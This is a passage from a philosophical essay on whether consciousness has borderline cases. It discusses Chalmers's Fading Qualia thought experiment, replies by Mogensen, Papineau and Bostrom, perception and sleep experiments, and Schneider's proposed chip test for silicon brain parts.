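The line could instead mark a change too small to notice. A person with one penny is in practice as poor as a person with nothing, but she has some money. Similarly, perhaps a sea anemone has a tiny amount of experience, such as a faint impulse to withdraw from something harmful, while a stone has none. The visual field that shrinks to a gray dot, an example Schwitzgebel credits to Charles Siewert, would also end with the loss of a tiny experience. Schwitzgebel calls this the Luminous Penny View. It avoids the dilemma because nobody would expect so small an experience to have large effects.

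It is hard to think of an animal that would have only a speck of experience. Lizards have complex visual abilities, so if they have visual experience at all, they presumably have more than a speck. The same goes for ants and snails, which are simpler but still sense a good deal. Chalmers has followed this reasoning down to the thermostat, which can register only whether a room is too cold. Someone who doesn't want to attribute experience to thermostats has to find an animal with rich senses but only a speck of experience. Waking up raises a similar problem, since the half-awake brain is in a complicated state that seems unlikely to produce exactly one speck.

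Schwitzgebel assumes here that the smallest experience would also be the simplest. But if intensity can vary independently of content, as Morales holds, the smallest experience could be the least intense one, however detailed it is. A lizard could experience a whole detailed scene at very low intensity, and its distant ancestors could have experienced equally detailed scenes at even lower intensities.

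This version is better, but its defender still has to say where intensity starts. If any sharing of information produces a little intensity, almost everything with interacting parts has some experience, and the view is close to panpsychism. If intensity starts only above a certain amount of sharing, that amount needs an explanation, just as the exact number of systems in the workspace did.

### Keeping the sharp line anyway

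Schwitzgebel argues against the view that consciousness is one of many exact properties, the first requiring a workspace of size 1, the next a workspace of size 2, and so on, though we cannot tell which. If something important changes at the crucial size, he says, we should be able to find evidence of it, and if nothing important changes, we have no reason to care about that property more than about its neighbours. An epistemicist would accept that nothing important changes, since she says the same about heaps. But that makes consciousness like a heap, which most defenders of a sharp line set out to deny.

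People who deny that consciousness has borderline cases can also give up naturalism. Schwitzgebel argues that consciousness probably has borderline cases if it depends on brain processes or functions of the kind that scientists study, and if not everything is conscious. He acknowledges that someone who is certain there are no borderline cases can reject one of these assumptions instead. Goff's argument for panpsychism takes this approach. If the certainty rests only on a failure to imagine a borderline state from the inside, it is a weak reason to abandon naturalism, because that failure would occur whether or not there were such states. If it rests on a theory of what introspection reveals, as Goff's does, the dispute is about that theory.

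### Whale oil and the silicon duplicate

The philosopher David Papineau also thinks it can be indeterminate whether something is conscious, but for a reason unrelated to degrees of consciousness. In *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?*, Papineau (2003) assumes that experiences are material. Researchers might discover a physical property, P, that people have whenever they report pain and lack whenever they deny it. Anything with P would also have a structural property, S, which is the causal organization of the pain mechanism without its particular chemistry. People would always have P and S together, so studying people could never show which of the two is pain.

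A silicon duplicate of a person can't help us decide between P and S, although it seems an ideal test because it has S but not P. Like Joe, it will say the same things whether or not it feels anything. Papineau adds that the same is true of a human being with a silicon prosthesis in place of her damaged pain mechanisms, so her saying that it hurt would not help either.

Papineau thinks that the concept of pain refers to whatever it tracks in human beings, and that P and S are equally good candidates, so he doesn't infer that there is a hidden fact about the duplicate's pain. He borrows an example from Ned Block, in which an Inuit community has a word for whale oil and then encounters a petroleum product that looks and works just like it. The word applies to the new product if it referred to anything with the right look and use, but not if it referred to a substance with a certain chemistry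 or origin. Perhaps nothing in the community's past use of the word settled which it was. In that case, someone who knew all about the product's chemistry and uses but still asked whether it was really whale oil would not be asking about any further fact. Papineau says the same of someone who asks whether the duplicate is really in pain, or whether it is conscious at all.

Schwitzgebel calls this kind "indeterminacy" and contrasts it with the in-between cases he defends. The two have different implications for a complete silicon duplicate such as Robot. If consciousness is a functional property, Robot is exactly as conscious as the spectator. If it is a biological property of neurons, Robot is not conscious at all, and only Joe could be an in-between case. On Papineau's view, the indeterminacy remains after the surgeon finishes the operation.

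| | If consciousness is functional | If consciousness needs enough neurons | If nothing settles which property "conscious" names |
|---|---|---|---|
| The spectator | Conscious | Conscious | Conscious |
| Joe | Conscious | Possibly borderline | Indeterminate |
| Robot | Conscious | Not conscious | Indeterminate |

Papineau anticipates the protest that it cannot be vague how the duplicate feels. He replies that the duplicate definitely feels as it does, and that it is vague only whether our words apply. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that it may be vague whether the duplicate is conscious at all, because anything that definitely feels some way is conscious. He seems to mean only that the duplicate is in a definite condition, as slugs, plants and stones are, and that there is no sharp boundary between the things the phrase "like something to be" applies to and the rest. Readers will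 probably still want to know whether the duplicate's condition includes any experience. Papineau attributes this to an illusion that pain is something over and above P and S. Dualists believe that pain is something more, so his diagnosis will persuade only materialists.

Schwitzgebel is less sure that kind indeterminacy exists. He thinks that experiences share one obvious property and that "conscious" refers to it. If he is wrong, his argument still holds as long as each candidate property comes in degrees.

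Chin takes the problem seriously but is more hopeful. Biologists disagree about what counts as a species. Chin argues that different groups of biologists can legitimately decide what the word refers to in their own research, and that scientists who study consciousness could do the same. Block has objected that people would then ask the old question in new terms, such as whether a newly classified creature's "consciousness" feels like ours. A decision about a word would also be little comfort to a patient about to have the operation who wanted to know whether she would feel anything afterwards.

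### Seeing a word or missing it

Laboratory experiments can show whether particular experiences tend to arrive all at once, though they cannot settle these disputes. Most people consciously see a picture that appears for 200 milliseconds before a pattern covers it, but they usually do not see one that appears for only 30 milliseconds. At durations in between, they are often unsure whether there was a picture, and Schwitzgebel suggests that some of these cases could be borderline.

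The average result reveals little about whether consciousness changes gradually or abruptly, because someone who sees a picture clearly on half of the trials and misses it completely on the rest has the same average as someone who half sees it every time. Researchers therefore look at how the individual answers are distributed. *Consciousness of targets during the attentional blink* (Nieuwenhuis and de Kleijn, 2010) explains that models of consciousness differ over which kind of change to expect. A gradual change should produce many ratings in the middle of a visibility scale, while an abrupt one should produce ratings clustered at the ends.

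Many of the experiments use the attentional blink. Letters, words or pictures flash in rapid succession, and the participant looks for two targets among them. If the second target comes a few tenths of a second after the first, she often misses it, although she would have seen it easily on its own. Sergent and Dehaene (2004), in *Is Consciousness a Gradual Phenomenon?*, asked participants to rate the visibility of the second target, a word, on a continuous scale. The ratings fell into two clusters. Participants either saw the word as well as they saw words outside the blink or did not detect it at all. Sergent and Dehaene took this as support for models in which activity has to reverberate through the brain before a person consciously sees anything.

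In a direct reply, *Is conscious perception gradual or dichotomous?* (Overgaard and colleagues, 2006) compared different methods of reporting in a visual task and found support for several levels of conscious perception. Researchers on this side of the debate often use the four-point Perceptual Awareness Scale, which runs from no experience to a clear experience. People do use its two middle points, a brief glimpse and an almost clear experience.

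Other researchers avoid ratings and measure errors. Asplund, Fougnie and colleagues (2014) did this with the attentional blink in *The attentional blink reveals the probabilistic nature of discrete conscious perception*. When people answer by picking a point on a colour wheel, for example, a pure guess lands within 30 degrees of the right colour one time in six. Suppose someone sees the colour on half the trials, always answers within 30 degrees when she does, and guesses the rest of the time. About 58 percent of her answers will be within 30 degrees, and the others will be scattered evenly around the rest of the wheel. Someone who sees the colour dimly on every trial could get the same score, but most of her errors would be near misses. Asplund and colleagues found the first pattern. Bringing the two targets closer together in time made people more likely to miss the second one, but when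 they saw it, they reported it just as precisely.

Sy, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Conscious perception can be both graded and discrete*, found both patterns with one method. Their participants reported the tilt of a striped pattern hidden among flashes of visual noise. When participants had to judge the tilt of two targets, the targets competed and answers about the second became less precise. When participants had to switch from judging one feature to judging another, they guessed more often instead. *Two faces of perceptual awareness during the attentional blink* reports a similar split. People had partial knowledge of the second target if the first had spread their attention over more than one location, but showed no sign of it if their attention had stayed on one.

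These results depend on the assumption that evenly scattered answers are guesses, which Cohen, Keefe and Brady (2023) reject in *Perceptual Awareness Occurs Along a Graded Continuum*. Orange looks more like red than yellow does, but green and blue look about equally unlike red. If a person has only a weak signal that the target was red, random noise in her visual system can make almost any of the dissimilar colours seem the best match. Her answers will scatter around the wheel as though she were guessing, even though she had some information every time. The three researchers built this into a model with a single continuum of signal strength. It accounted well for the answers of 112 adults across four kinds of experiment, including the attentional blink and pictures covered by a later pattern. So an even scatter of errors may not be good evidence of all-or-none perception. The model doesn't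 explain away Sergent and Dehaene's two clusters as easily, because their participants were rating what they saw.

More recent work suggests that the pattern also depends on what else a person is doing. *Gradedness of gist perception with scenes depends on concurrent task load* measured how well people took in the general character of a scene while they did another task, and found that their awareness was more graded when the other task was harder. This is a problem both for the view that experience is always all-or-none and for the proposal that how graded it is depends only on the level of processing. On that proposal, people see colours by degrees, for example, but grasp the meanings of words all at once. In the study, the pattern changed even though the level of processing stayed the same, since people were always taking in the scene's general character. The study explicitly does not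 claim to decide between discrete and continuous theories.

### What a rating in the middle means

A participant could rate the visibility of a word at 40 out of 100 in at least three situations. She may definitely have seen something, such as a grey smudge with no readable letters, in which case the content of her experience was poor. She may be unsure whether she saw the word or only expected to, and have chosen a middling number to be safe. Or it may be indeterminate whether she experienced the word at all.

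The Perceptual Awareness Scale is more informative, but it does not support the case for borderline consciousness. The next point above "no experience" on the scale is "a brief glimpse", which is a definite experience. People who choose it are reporting that they saw something, which is evidence that experience can be poor or faint. A borderline case would have to lie between these two points, and the scale has no option there.

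Answers near that gap also depend on how cautious people are. *Comment on 'Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures'* discusses an experiment in which participants changed their awareness ratings to avoid punishment. The experimenters worried that people who need a lot of evidence before reporting a glimpse will rate some very weak experiences as "no experience". The comment replies that this worry is old and no reason to give up ratings altogether. But people could just as easily rate a borderline case as "no experience", so a cluster of these ratings does not show that experience was entirely absent in every case.

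Caution does not seem to explain the attentional blink itself. *Distinct neural bases of subcomponents of the attentional blink* found that the blink reduced people's sensitivity to the second target but not their readiness to choose one answer over another. It also linked failures to detect a target and failures to identify it to different patterns of brain activity. This helps distinguish a person who missed the word from one who saw a smudge, but distinguishing a very faint experience of a smudge from a borderline one would require a theory of consciousness.

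### Falling asleep and going under

In perception experiments, the participant is conscious throughout, and the question is only whether she experiences a particular target. Sleep and anaesthesia are more relevant to the question about Joe, because all experience might disappear during them.

Li, Ilina and colleagues (2025), in *Falling asleep follows a predictable bifurcation dynamic*, studied the brain's electrical activity as people fell asleep. They used features of the recordings, such as the strength of different rhythms, as coordinates to trace each person's path from wakefulness to sleep. The path was smooth until it reached a tipping point. Yglesias, in *Falling asleep follows a brain “tipping point”, Imperial-led study shows*, reports that the team used overnight recordings from more than a thousand people and that the tipping point came about four and a half minutes before sleep.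 The University of Surrey compares it to a stick that bends gradually until it snaps.

The study's supplementary notes define a bifurcation as a change in the kind of behaviour a system shows when some condition varies smoothly. Sebastián and Martínez's equation for vividness has one at L = −0.25, where vividness loses the level it had been settling at. Li and colleagues found that a system recovers from small disturbances more slowly as it nears the tipping point, and the equation illustrates this warning sign. When L is 0, a small disturbance to a vivid experience dies away at a rate of 2 per unit of time. When L is −0.24, the rate is only 0.24, so recovery takes about eight times as long.

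However, the electrodes recorded only brain activity. People can have dreams and drifting images after they fall asleep, so the tipping point need not be the moment when experience ends. Schwitzgebel also cites research on anaesthesia, which found rapid transitions but also a variety of intermediate states, in which different brain networks changed at different times. Some patients also seem to be conscious under general anaesthesia. So researchers have not found one sudden change that always accompanies the loss of consciousness. This does not prove that there are borderline moments, since experience could still end at an exact point among the changes.

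Even if they had found a sudden change in most people on most nights, there could still be borderline cases. Dusk is short near the equator and long in Norway, but both places have a time that is neither clearly day nor clearly night. A brain that passes its tipping point in a few seconds may likewise be borderline conscious for part of that time. Other brains might stay in between for much longer, such as the brain of a fetus at a certain stage or of an animal that never develops further. Schwitzgebel accepts that sudden transitions may be typical in adult humans, and denies only that they always occur and always in exactly the right place.

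Joe's case differs from all of these because the surgeon's chips keep his brain working exactly as before. When a person misses a word, falls asleep or goes under anaesthesia, her brain starts to work differently, and a tipping point is a sudden change in how it works. Joe never passes a tipping point of this kind. If his experience still ended suddenly, the change of material alone would have to be the cause, and experiments on sleep and the attentional blink give no reason to expect that.

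## The view that the experience stays the same until it is gone

Chalmers allows two ways for experience to end during the operation. It can fade, which leaves Joe wrong about almost everything he experiences, or it can stop suddenly while it is still rich. Mogensen thinks that people who tie consciousness to living tissue can avoid both. On his account, the patient starts out determinately having the spectator's vivid experience of the game and ends up determinately having none. In between, it is indeterminate whether he has the vivid experience, but determinate that he has no other. So Joe never sees pink uniforms or hears a distant rumble.

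The account relies on a biological theory of consciousness that Mogensen considers, on which an experience is a pattern of activity in neural tissue. The same pattern in silicon would not be an experience, just as a clear, drinkable liquid that was not H₂O would not be water. Mogensen cites Dehaene's view that conscious experience involves synchronized activity that binds groups of neurons across the brain, though Dehaene himself sees no reason why a simulation of the right circuits would not be conscious. On this theory, the vivid experience of the game is one brain-wide pattern, and a duller experience would be another. The chips keep the first pattern going, so the second never occurs. But as more chips are added, it becomes less clear that the pattern is still a pattern of brain activity, because there is no exact amount of neural tissue that a brain needs.

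Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle. Aristotle's admirers replace the bronze with gold, one tiny piece at a time, without changing the statue's shape. For a while it is indeterminate whether there is a bronze of Aristotle on the pedestal, but there is never a bronze of any other philosopher.

The theory need not single out neurons. Whether something is biological is also vague, so a theory that requires living material of any kind could use the same reply. This helps with an objection David Mathers made on an online forum where Mogensen had shared a working-paper version in March 2024. Mathers argued that if kinds of experience are kinds of neural activity, we can be sure, before meeting any aliens, that those without neurons have no experience. He doubted that a theory could include such aliens in a principled way and still exclude a robot that works just as a human does.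 A requirement of living tissue would include at least some of them, though Mathers suspected that it appeals to people only because of a primitive feeling that dead matter cannot feel. Mathers objects to biological theories in general. Mogensen does not argue that such a theory is true, only that the Fading Qualia argument does not refute it.

Mogensen has to assume that consciousness has borderline cases, which Chalmers denies. Mogensen argues that in this context the denial comes close to begging the question. What counts as brain activity is obviously vague, so anyone who thinks consciousness is a form of brain activity already has a good reason to expect borderline cases. Chalmers would need an independent argument that there are none.

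### Eleven places to draw the line

To see how the first reply works, suppose that the surgeon replaces one percent of the neurons at a time, and that there are eleven admissible ways of making "brain activity" exact. On the strictest sharpening, the activity still counts as brain activity when 45 percent of the neurons are silicon, but not when 46 percent are. On the next, it still counts at 46 percent but not at 47, and so on up to a sharpening on which it still counts at 55 percent but not at 56. The patient has the vivid experience if and only if the activity counts.

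| Neurons replaced | Sharpenings on which the patient has the vivid experience | "He has the vivid experience" is |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 11 of 11 | True |
| 46% | 10 of 11 | Neither true nor false |
| 50% | 6 of 11 | Neither true nor false |
| 55% | 1 of 11 | Neither true nor false |
| 56% | 0 of 11 | False |

If Joe is the patient at 50 percent, he has the experience on the six sharpenings that put the line at 50 through 55, and lacks it on the five that put it lower. The numbers are invented, and real usage would not set exact limits on which lines are admissible, but the structure does not depend on these details.

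Each of the eleven steps from 45 to 56 percent is the last step with experience on exactly one sharpening. The step from 50 to 51 percent, for example, is the last only on the sharpening that draws the line at 50. No other step is the last on any sharpening. So every sentence that names a particular step as the last is either false or neither true nor false, and Mogensen can say that there is no particular step at which a vivid experience determinately vanishes. But every sharpening has a last step, so the sentence "some step takes the patient from the vivid experience to none" is true, as he acknowledges.

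Chalmers could object that he finds this sentence incredible, but his reason is that a sudden end would require a break in the laws of nature at an arbitrary point. The sharpenings are only ways of using a phrase, so drawing the line at 50 percent doesn't mean that anything in the patient's head changes abruptly there. If the experience is the brain activity, a full description of the tissue, the chips and what they are doing leaves out nothing further that might switch off. A dualist can't say this as easily. If experience is something beyond brain activity, it seems fair to ask whether Joe still has it, even after everyone has agreed that what is in his skull is a borderline case of a brain.

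Some supervaluationists also speak of degrees of truth, and count a sentence as truer the more sharpenings it is true on. The claim that the patient has the vivid experience then falls from fully true at 45 percent to six elevenths true at 50 and wholly untrue at 56. Mogensen says that consciousness then degrades gradually in some sense, but this should not be confused with dimming. At 50 percent, Joe sees bright red on six of the sharpenings and nothing on the other five, and there is no sharpening on which he sees anything in between.

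### Whether Joe is mistaken

Joe still says, and presumably believes, that the uniforms look bright red to him. In the example, he is right on six sharpenings and wrong on the other five. Error alone doesn't violate Chalmers's premise that *conscious* beings are generally right about their experience, because Joe would have to be both conscious and wrong. This answers the objection that Mogensen has only made the massive error indeterminate instead of removing it.

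| Claim about Joe at 50 percent | True on | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| He has a muted experience | 0 of 11 | False |
| He is wrong that the uniforms look bright red to him | 5 of 11 | Neither true nor false |
| He has some experience and is wrong that the uniforms look bright red to him | 0 of 11 | False |
| He has some experience and is wrong that he determinately has some | 6 of 11 | Neither true nor false |

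The third row matters most. On the sharpenings where Joe has some experience, that experience is vivid and he describes it correctly. On those where his description is wrong, he has no experience and is in the same position as Robot, whose false reports Chalmers already tolerates. So no conscious person in the series is out of touch with the colours and sounds he experiences. It is indeterminate whether Joe is in error, but determinate that he does not make the kind of error Chalmers finds incredible.

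The fourth row is harder to accept. If someone asks Joe whether he is definitely conscious, he will say "of course", because the spectator would. That answer is false, since on some sharpenings he has no experience. But on six sharpenings he is conscious when he gives it. It is therefore indeterminate whether there is a conscious person who is wrong about whether he is determinately conscious.

Mogensen is not troubled by Joe's mistaken claim to be determinately conscious. Chalmers presents the accuracy of introspection as an observed regularity, but nobody has observed how well borderline cases introspect, because there are no uncontroversial borderline cases. The mistake is also far smaller than confusing pink with red. Joe has no false belief about how anything looks or sounds, and ordinary people have had no practice in telling determinate experience from borderline experience.

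A more general worry is that the same causes produce the same reports throughout the series. On Mogensen's account, those reports are true at 45 percent and false at 56, although nothing in how the patient forms them has changed. *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* uses a similar point against Chalmers. Schwitzgebel observes that Chalmers's intended audience trusts an ordinary person's reports and doubts Robot's. They could extend the trust down the series or the doubt up it, and the series gives no reason to prefer either. Someone who argues this way can accept that Joe is both conscious and badly mistaken. Mogensen doesn't need to accept this, which is an advantage for anyone who finds Joe's mistakes as bizarre as Chalmers does.

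Schwitzgebel also mentions that Robot may not introspect at all, because introspection must be directed at a real experience. If so, Mogensen could say that it is indeterminate whether Joe introspects. Joe would then not even be an indeterminate case of introspection going wrong, because on the five sharpenings where his reports are false, he would not be introspecting.

Critics seem to have published little about the paper so far, perhaps because Mogensen's final version appeared only in late 2025. The forum comments mostly concern functionalism in general. One commenter, MichaelStJules, argued that introspection responds only to causal structure, so a brain and an exact simulation of it would form the same beliefs about their experience. It would then be a surprising coincidence if those beliefs were true of the brain and false of the simulation. This is a problem for anyone who thinks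 Robot has no experience, regardless of how the transition happens. It does not count against indeterminacy in particular, and Chalmers's argument was supposed to work without it.

### A sentence in ever fainter pencil

Epistemicists can't accept the first reply as it stands, because they think that "brain activity" has an exact boundary that nobody can know. If the boundary lies at 52 percent, the patient has a vivid experience of the game when 52 percent of his neurons are silicon and none after the next step, which in reality could be the replacement of a single neuron. Chalmers calls this sudden end arbitrary. Mogensen's second reply is that it is not as strange as it sounds. He offers the same reply to readers who are uneasy that, for supervaluationists, there is always some last step.

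He imagines writing "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" over and over down a page, pressing more lightly each time, until the pencil leaves no sentence at all. Every legible sentence, however faint, describes the socks as bright yellow, not cream. The vehicle, the marks on the paper, deteriorates, while the content stays the same until there is no sentence left.

Experiences also have contents and vehicles. When the spectator sees a triangle of yellow fabric on a player's jersey, the fabric is yellow and triangular, but his experience of it is presumably neither. Mogensen proposes that the operation gradually degrades the vehicle without changing the content. The uniforms look as bright as ever to the patient until the vehicle is too degraded to support any content, and then they don't look any way to him. Epistemicists already have to believe that replacing one particular neuron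 can turn a brain into something that is not a brain. If experience requires a brain, they should be willing to accept that a vivid experience ends with the same replacement.

The pencil analogy removes only some of the mystery. Fading writing keeps its content for so long because a reader needs only to recognize the letters, which she can do nearly as well when they are faint as when they are dark. In the patient's case, we would need to explain why a pattern with 48 percent living neurons can support the experience of a whole basketball game, while one with 47 percent can support no experience at all. The chips pass on every signal, so the pattern is no harder for the rest of the brain to read. The only explanation left is that the pattern has stopped being brain activity, which will satisfy only someone who already thinks that experience is brain activity. Mogensen's reply can rely on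 that assumption because it defends people who hold it. But a reader who is undecided between Chalmers and a biological theory may still find the point where experience ends arbitrary.

The word "degraded" is also easy to misread. In the published paper, Mogensen identifies the vehicle with the conscious experience itself, so Joe's experience does in a sense decline as his neurons disappear. But Joe need not feel this decline. Just as a faint sentence is still a whole sentence, the patient just short of the line still has a whole experience, though living tissue makes up less of it than before. The decline therefore differs from both a change to pink and a loss of felt intensity.

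Robot must in some sense still represent the bright uniforms after the experience has gone, since it still describes the game correctly. Mogensen allows that an unconscious vehicle with a similar content may arise alongside the conscious one, as long as having a content does not itself require consciousness. So the operation could leave Robot with accurate information about the uniforms' colours even though they no longer look any way to it.

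### What introspection can reach

The pencil analogy also bears on whether Joe would notice anything. Someone looking at the page can see that the writing has become faint, because she can look at the marks themselves. If Joe could likewise inspect the vehicle of his own experience, we might expect him to see it deteriorating.

Mogensen replies that people have very little access to the vehicles of their experiences. He draws on an observation that goes back at least to the philosopher G. E. Moore in 1903. If a person tries to attend to her experience of a blue sky, she ends up attending to the blue of the sky and doesn't find a second, mental blue alongside it. Philosophers call this the transparency of experience, because we seem to look through an experience at what it presents.

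On the strong version, we cannot become aware by introspection of any intrinsic feature of an experience apart from its content. Mogensen needs only a weaker version, on which such awareness is at least rare or difficult. He uses it to argue that Joe could be bafflingly out of touch with his experience only if he were wrong about its content. But Joe says that the uniforms are bright red and yellow, and his experience presents them that way, so he gets the content right. If his experience also differs from the spectator's in some way unrelated to content, it is no surprise that he misses the difference, since the rest of us usually miss such things too.

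The weak version is easier to defend because it allows a few exceptions. A person who takes off her glasses can tell that her view has become blurred without thinking that the furniture has. She seems to be aware of her experience and not just of the room, though some philosophers would say that the blurred experience only presents the edges of things less definitely. A defender of the strong version has to explain every example of this kind.

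Too many exceptions to transparency would be a problem, though, and pain may provide them. People easily notice how bad a headache is. If the badness is part of what the pain presents, Joe's headache presents the same throbbing as the spectator's, and there is no change for him to miss. But Morales argues that intensity is separate from content. If he is right, people introspect something besides content whenever they notice a pain getting worse. Mogensen could then no longer excuse Joe for missing a drop in intensity by saying that such things are hard to notice. He would have to say that the intensity does not drop, perhaps because it depends on the pattern of activity, which the chips preserve. His account allows him to say this, but transparency would no longer explain why Joe notices no change.

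### Replacing only the neurons for vision

So far it has not mattered which neurons the surgeon replaces first. Suppose he starts with the ones that carry visual information and stops when all of them are silicon, leaving the neurons for hearing, smell and thought untouched. If experience requires living neurons, it seems Joe should now hear the crowd and smell the junk food but see nothing. Searle's patient, who finds himself going blind, is in roughly this position.

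This would revive Chalmers's argument, because Joe would determinately be conscious and would insist that he could see the players when he had no visual experience. Mogensen therefore has to deny that Joe loses only his visual experience. In his 2024 working paper, he called the assumption behind this denial the greatest weakness of his reply.

The assumption is neural holism, the view that the activity that encodes sounds is conscious only as part of a larger pattern of brain activity, which combines information from many groups of neurons into one coherent representation. If the larger pattern still counts as brain activity, Joe has the whole original experience, including the sight of the game. If it does not count, he has none of it, not even the sounds. If it is indeterminate whether the pattern counts, it is also indeterminate whether he has any part of the experience.

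Suppose that visual neurons make up 30 percent of the brain, and that only the share of living neurons decides whether activity counts as brain activity. If a surgeon replaces Joe's visual neurons with chips, the activity counts on all eleven cut-offs. Joe determinately sees the game in full colour, although every part of his brain that carries visual information is a chip. If a surgeon instead replaces the other 70 percent of a second patient's neurons, the activity counts on none of the cut-offs. That patient determinately sees nothing, although his visual neurons are all alive and working normally. Someone attracted to a biological theory might have expected the opposite in both cases. A holist could avoid these results by denying that a simple percentage decides what counts as a brain, but she still has to say that sight and hearing are kept or lost together.

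The statue example does not support neural holism. If Aristotle's admirers replaced the statue's head with a gold one and left the rest alone, the torso would still be bronze, because bronze does not need to be part of a larger bronze object to be bronze. According to neural holism, experience is different, and that claim needs separate support.

Mogensen finds that support in phenomenal holism, a view about experience rather than the brain. On this view, the spectator who sees the players and hears the crowd has one total experience that includes both. The total experience comes first, and its parts are conscious only because they belong to it. This would explain why a person's experiences at a given moment are always joined, whereas someone who starts with separate experiences has to explain what joins them. If a total experience is a brain-wide pattern and its parts are parts of that pattern,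 as a biological theorist might naturally assume, then phenomenal holism leads to neural holism.

Mogensen's version of holism is weaker than some. Tim Bayne, a leading defender of holism, seems to hold that the same experience could not occur as part of two different total experiences. Mogensen thinks a pain might well persist while everything around it changes, as a sound wave can pass from air into water. He requires only that the pain belong to some total experience at each moment, just as the wave must always be a disturbance in some medium. Holism also gets some support from global workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when the brain shares it widely. But Lee argued in a 2014 paper that workspace theories are compatible with the view that experiences are built up from independent parts. Mogensen thinks his weaker version avoids Lee's objections, though he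 doesn't argue for this in detail.

One objection is that people who are blind because of damage to the visual cortex still hear and smell normally. If the sounds could not be conscious without the whole original pattern, these people should have no experience at all. Mogensen answers that a blind person's remaining neurons form a complete pattern of brain activity that represents the world without any visual information. Joe's remaining neurons belong to a whole made of neurons and chips, which represents the world with visual information included. There is doubt about whether the whole is biological only in Joe's case.

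This identifies a difference between the two, but it is not clear why the difference should matter. Joe's living neurons for hearing, smell and thought are still connected with one another and still bind activity together across much of the brain. They could form a smaller brain-wide pattern that exchanges signals with some chips. Phenomenal holism allows this, because it requires only that Joe's hearing belong to some total experience, which could be one without sight. To exclude this possibility, Mogensen needs a further principle, for example that only the largest integrated pattern in a head can be a total experience. Without one, the patient could still lose sight alone and be massively mistaken.

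Holism may also be false. According to the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, visual experience can arise when visual areas at the back of the brain send signals back and forth, whether or not the rest of the brain takes part. If Lamme is right and experience also needs living neurons, replacing the visual areas would end visual experience but leave auditory experience unchanged.

Mogensen argues that this would also count against Chalmers. If Lamme is right, healthy people may often have experiences that they cannot introspect, because local activity at the back of the brain need not be available for report. Chalmers's premise about introspection would then be in doubt for reasons unrelated to silicon. This is a fair point, but it addresses only half of the problem. Lamme's theory leads us to expect people who fail to notice visual experiences they have, whereas Joe would have no visual experience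 and believe that he did. Someone could accept that people often cannot introspect their experiences and still be astonished by a rational person who reports a whole visual field that is not there.

In the published paper, Mogensen no longer calls the reliance on holism its greatest weakness, but admits something similar. Mogensen thinks it is hard to reject vagueness without begging the question against biological theories, whereas anyone can reject holism without doing so. Chalmers accepts holism, with some caveats, so he cannot easily object to this part of the reply. Block, perhaps the best-known defender of a biological theory, favours a local account much like Lamme's, so he cannot use the reply and has to say instead that Joe is conscious but wrong about his experience. A critic who wants to keep the Fading Qualia argument needs a reason to reject holism that leaves introspection reliable,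 and Mogensen suggests that Lee's argument might be a place to look for one.

### The same experience, but less of it

Bostrom had already proposed in 2006 that Joe's reds stay bright throughout. On his view, only the quantity of the experience falls, just as the quantity of pain is smaller when one patient has a toothache than when two do.

This makes sense only if two identical brains have two experiences rather than one. Besides the moral argument about copying a brain in pain, Bostrom offers an argument from cosmology. If the universe is infinite, as he thought the evidence suggested, then every possible state of a human brain almost certainly occurs somewhere. If identical brains shared a single experience, nobody could ever add pain to the world, because an identical pain would already exist elsewhere. We would also lose our reason to trust measurements. In an infinite universe, somebody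 misreads the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 3.1 kelvin when it is really 2.7. We can trust our reading of 2.7 because accurate readings are far more common than inaccurate ones, but they would not be more common if all the identical experiences of reading 2.7 counted as one.

Bostrom argues that a computer with unreliable parts could produce a fraction of an experience. Suppose a program would produce a conscious mind on a reliable machine, and someone runs it on a machine whose logic gates each have a 99 percent chance of giving the right output. The chance that even a thousand operations in a row go right is about one in 23,000, but in a very lucky run every operation could go right, and the machine would pass through the same states as a reliable one. Perfectly reliable gates would produce a full experience, while gates with purely random outputs would produce none,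 because the machine would only be mimicking the program by accident. Reliability can vary by any amount between these extremes, and no part of the experience depends on it more than any other part. Bostrom finds it implausible that the whole experience would appear at some exact level of reliability. He concludes that the quantity of experience varies smoothly, so a machine might produce, say, 0.85 of an experience whose quality is exactly the same as that of a full one.

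Bostrom then suggests that Joe's experience could fade in this way. Joe would not be overlooking any change in how the uniforms look, because there would be none. Bostrom concludes only that Chalmers has not shown that Robot has experience, not that Robot lacks it.

Mogensen objects that this account doesn't explain enough about the end of the series. If every reduction in quantity preserves the quality of the experience, Robot has the experience too. If the quality is preserved only until the last step, that step suddenly takes the patient from a vivid experience to none. Bostrom never challenges Chalmers's reasons for ruling out such a sudden end.

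Bostrom could answer that if every neuron contributed equally to the quantity of experience, the final replacement would remove only a minute fraction of an experience. That fraction would be vivid, but the quantity would still change continuously, as Chalmers thinks magnitudes in nature do. Mogensen's second reply also has a vivid experience ending in one step, so he can hardly object to the step itself, and his objection must be that Bostrom doesn't defend it.

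A more serious difficulty is that Joe's parts are reliable. Bostrom's fractions come from gates that might easily have given a different output, or from wires that only partly insulate two computers from each other. The surgeon's chips do everything the neurons did, just as dependably, so Bostrom's argument gives no reason to expect the quantity of Joe's experience to fall. Bostrom also assumes, for simplicity, that a digital computer running the right program would have experiences, and if so, Robot presumably has a whole experience. Someone who thinks only neurons support experience could say that the quantity depends on the number of living neurons, but would need a different argument for that.

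Half an experience is not the same thing as a claim that is half true. Mogensen's working paper shows the difference with the claim "Someone is in pain", which is no truer when two people are in pain than when one is. Bostrom brings the two ideas close together. He considers saying that it is indeterminate whether the unreliable machine runs the program, and replies that fractional quantities of experience could then be a more exact version of our rough concept of a mind.

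The difference would matter to anyone deciding whether to give Joe an aspirin. If he determinately has half the quantity of the spectator's headache, the aspirin would do him half as much good as it would do the spectator. If it is indeterminate whether he has the headache, it is also indeterminate whether the aspirin would relieve any pain, but if it did, it would relieve as much as it would for the spectator.

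## What this means for testing a partly artificial brain

Chalmers uses the surgeon's operation only as a thought experiment. The philosopher Susan Schneider wants someone to perform it, once the technology exists, and to treat the patient's reports as evidence about whether chips can support consciousness. She calls this the chip test.

In Schneider's (2016) test, set in 2045 at a brain-upgrade clinic called I,Brain, a customer stays awake while surgeons replace a part of her brain responsible for some aspect of her consciousness with a chip. She then checks whether she has lost anything, such as part of her visual field. Schneider thinks the customer would probably notice a loss, which would be a sign that the chip is made of the wrong material. If she notices nothing, the surgeons can go on to the next part. Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*,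 describe a temporary version, in which a chip takes over from one brain region while that region's own activity is suppressed and the person introspects.

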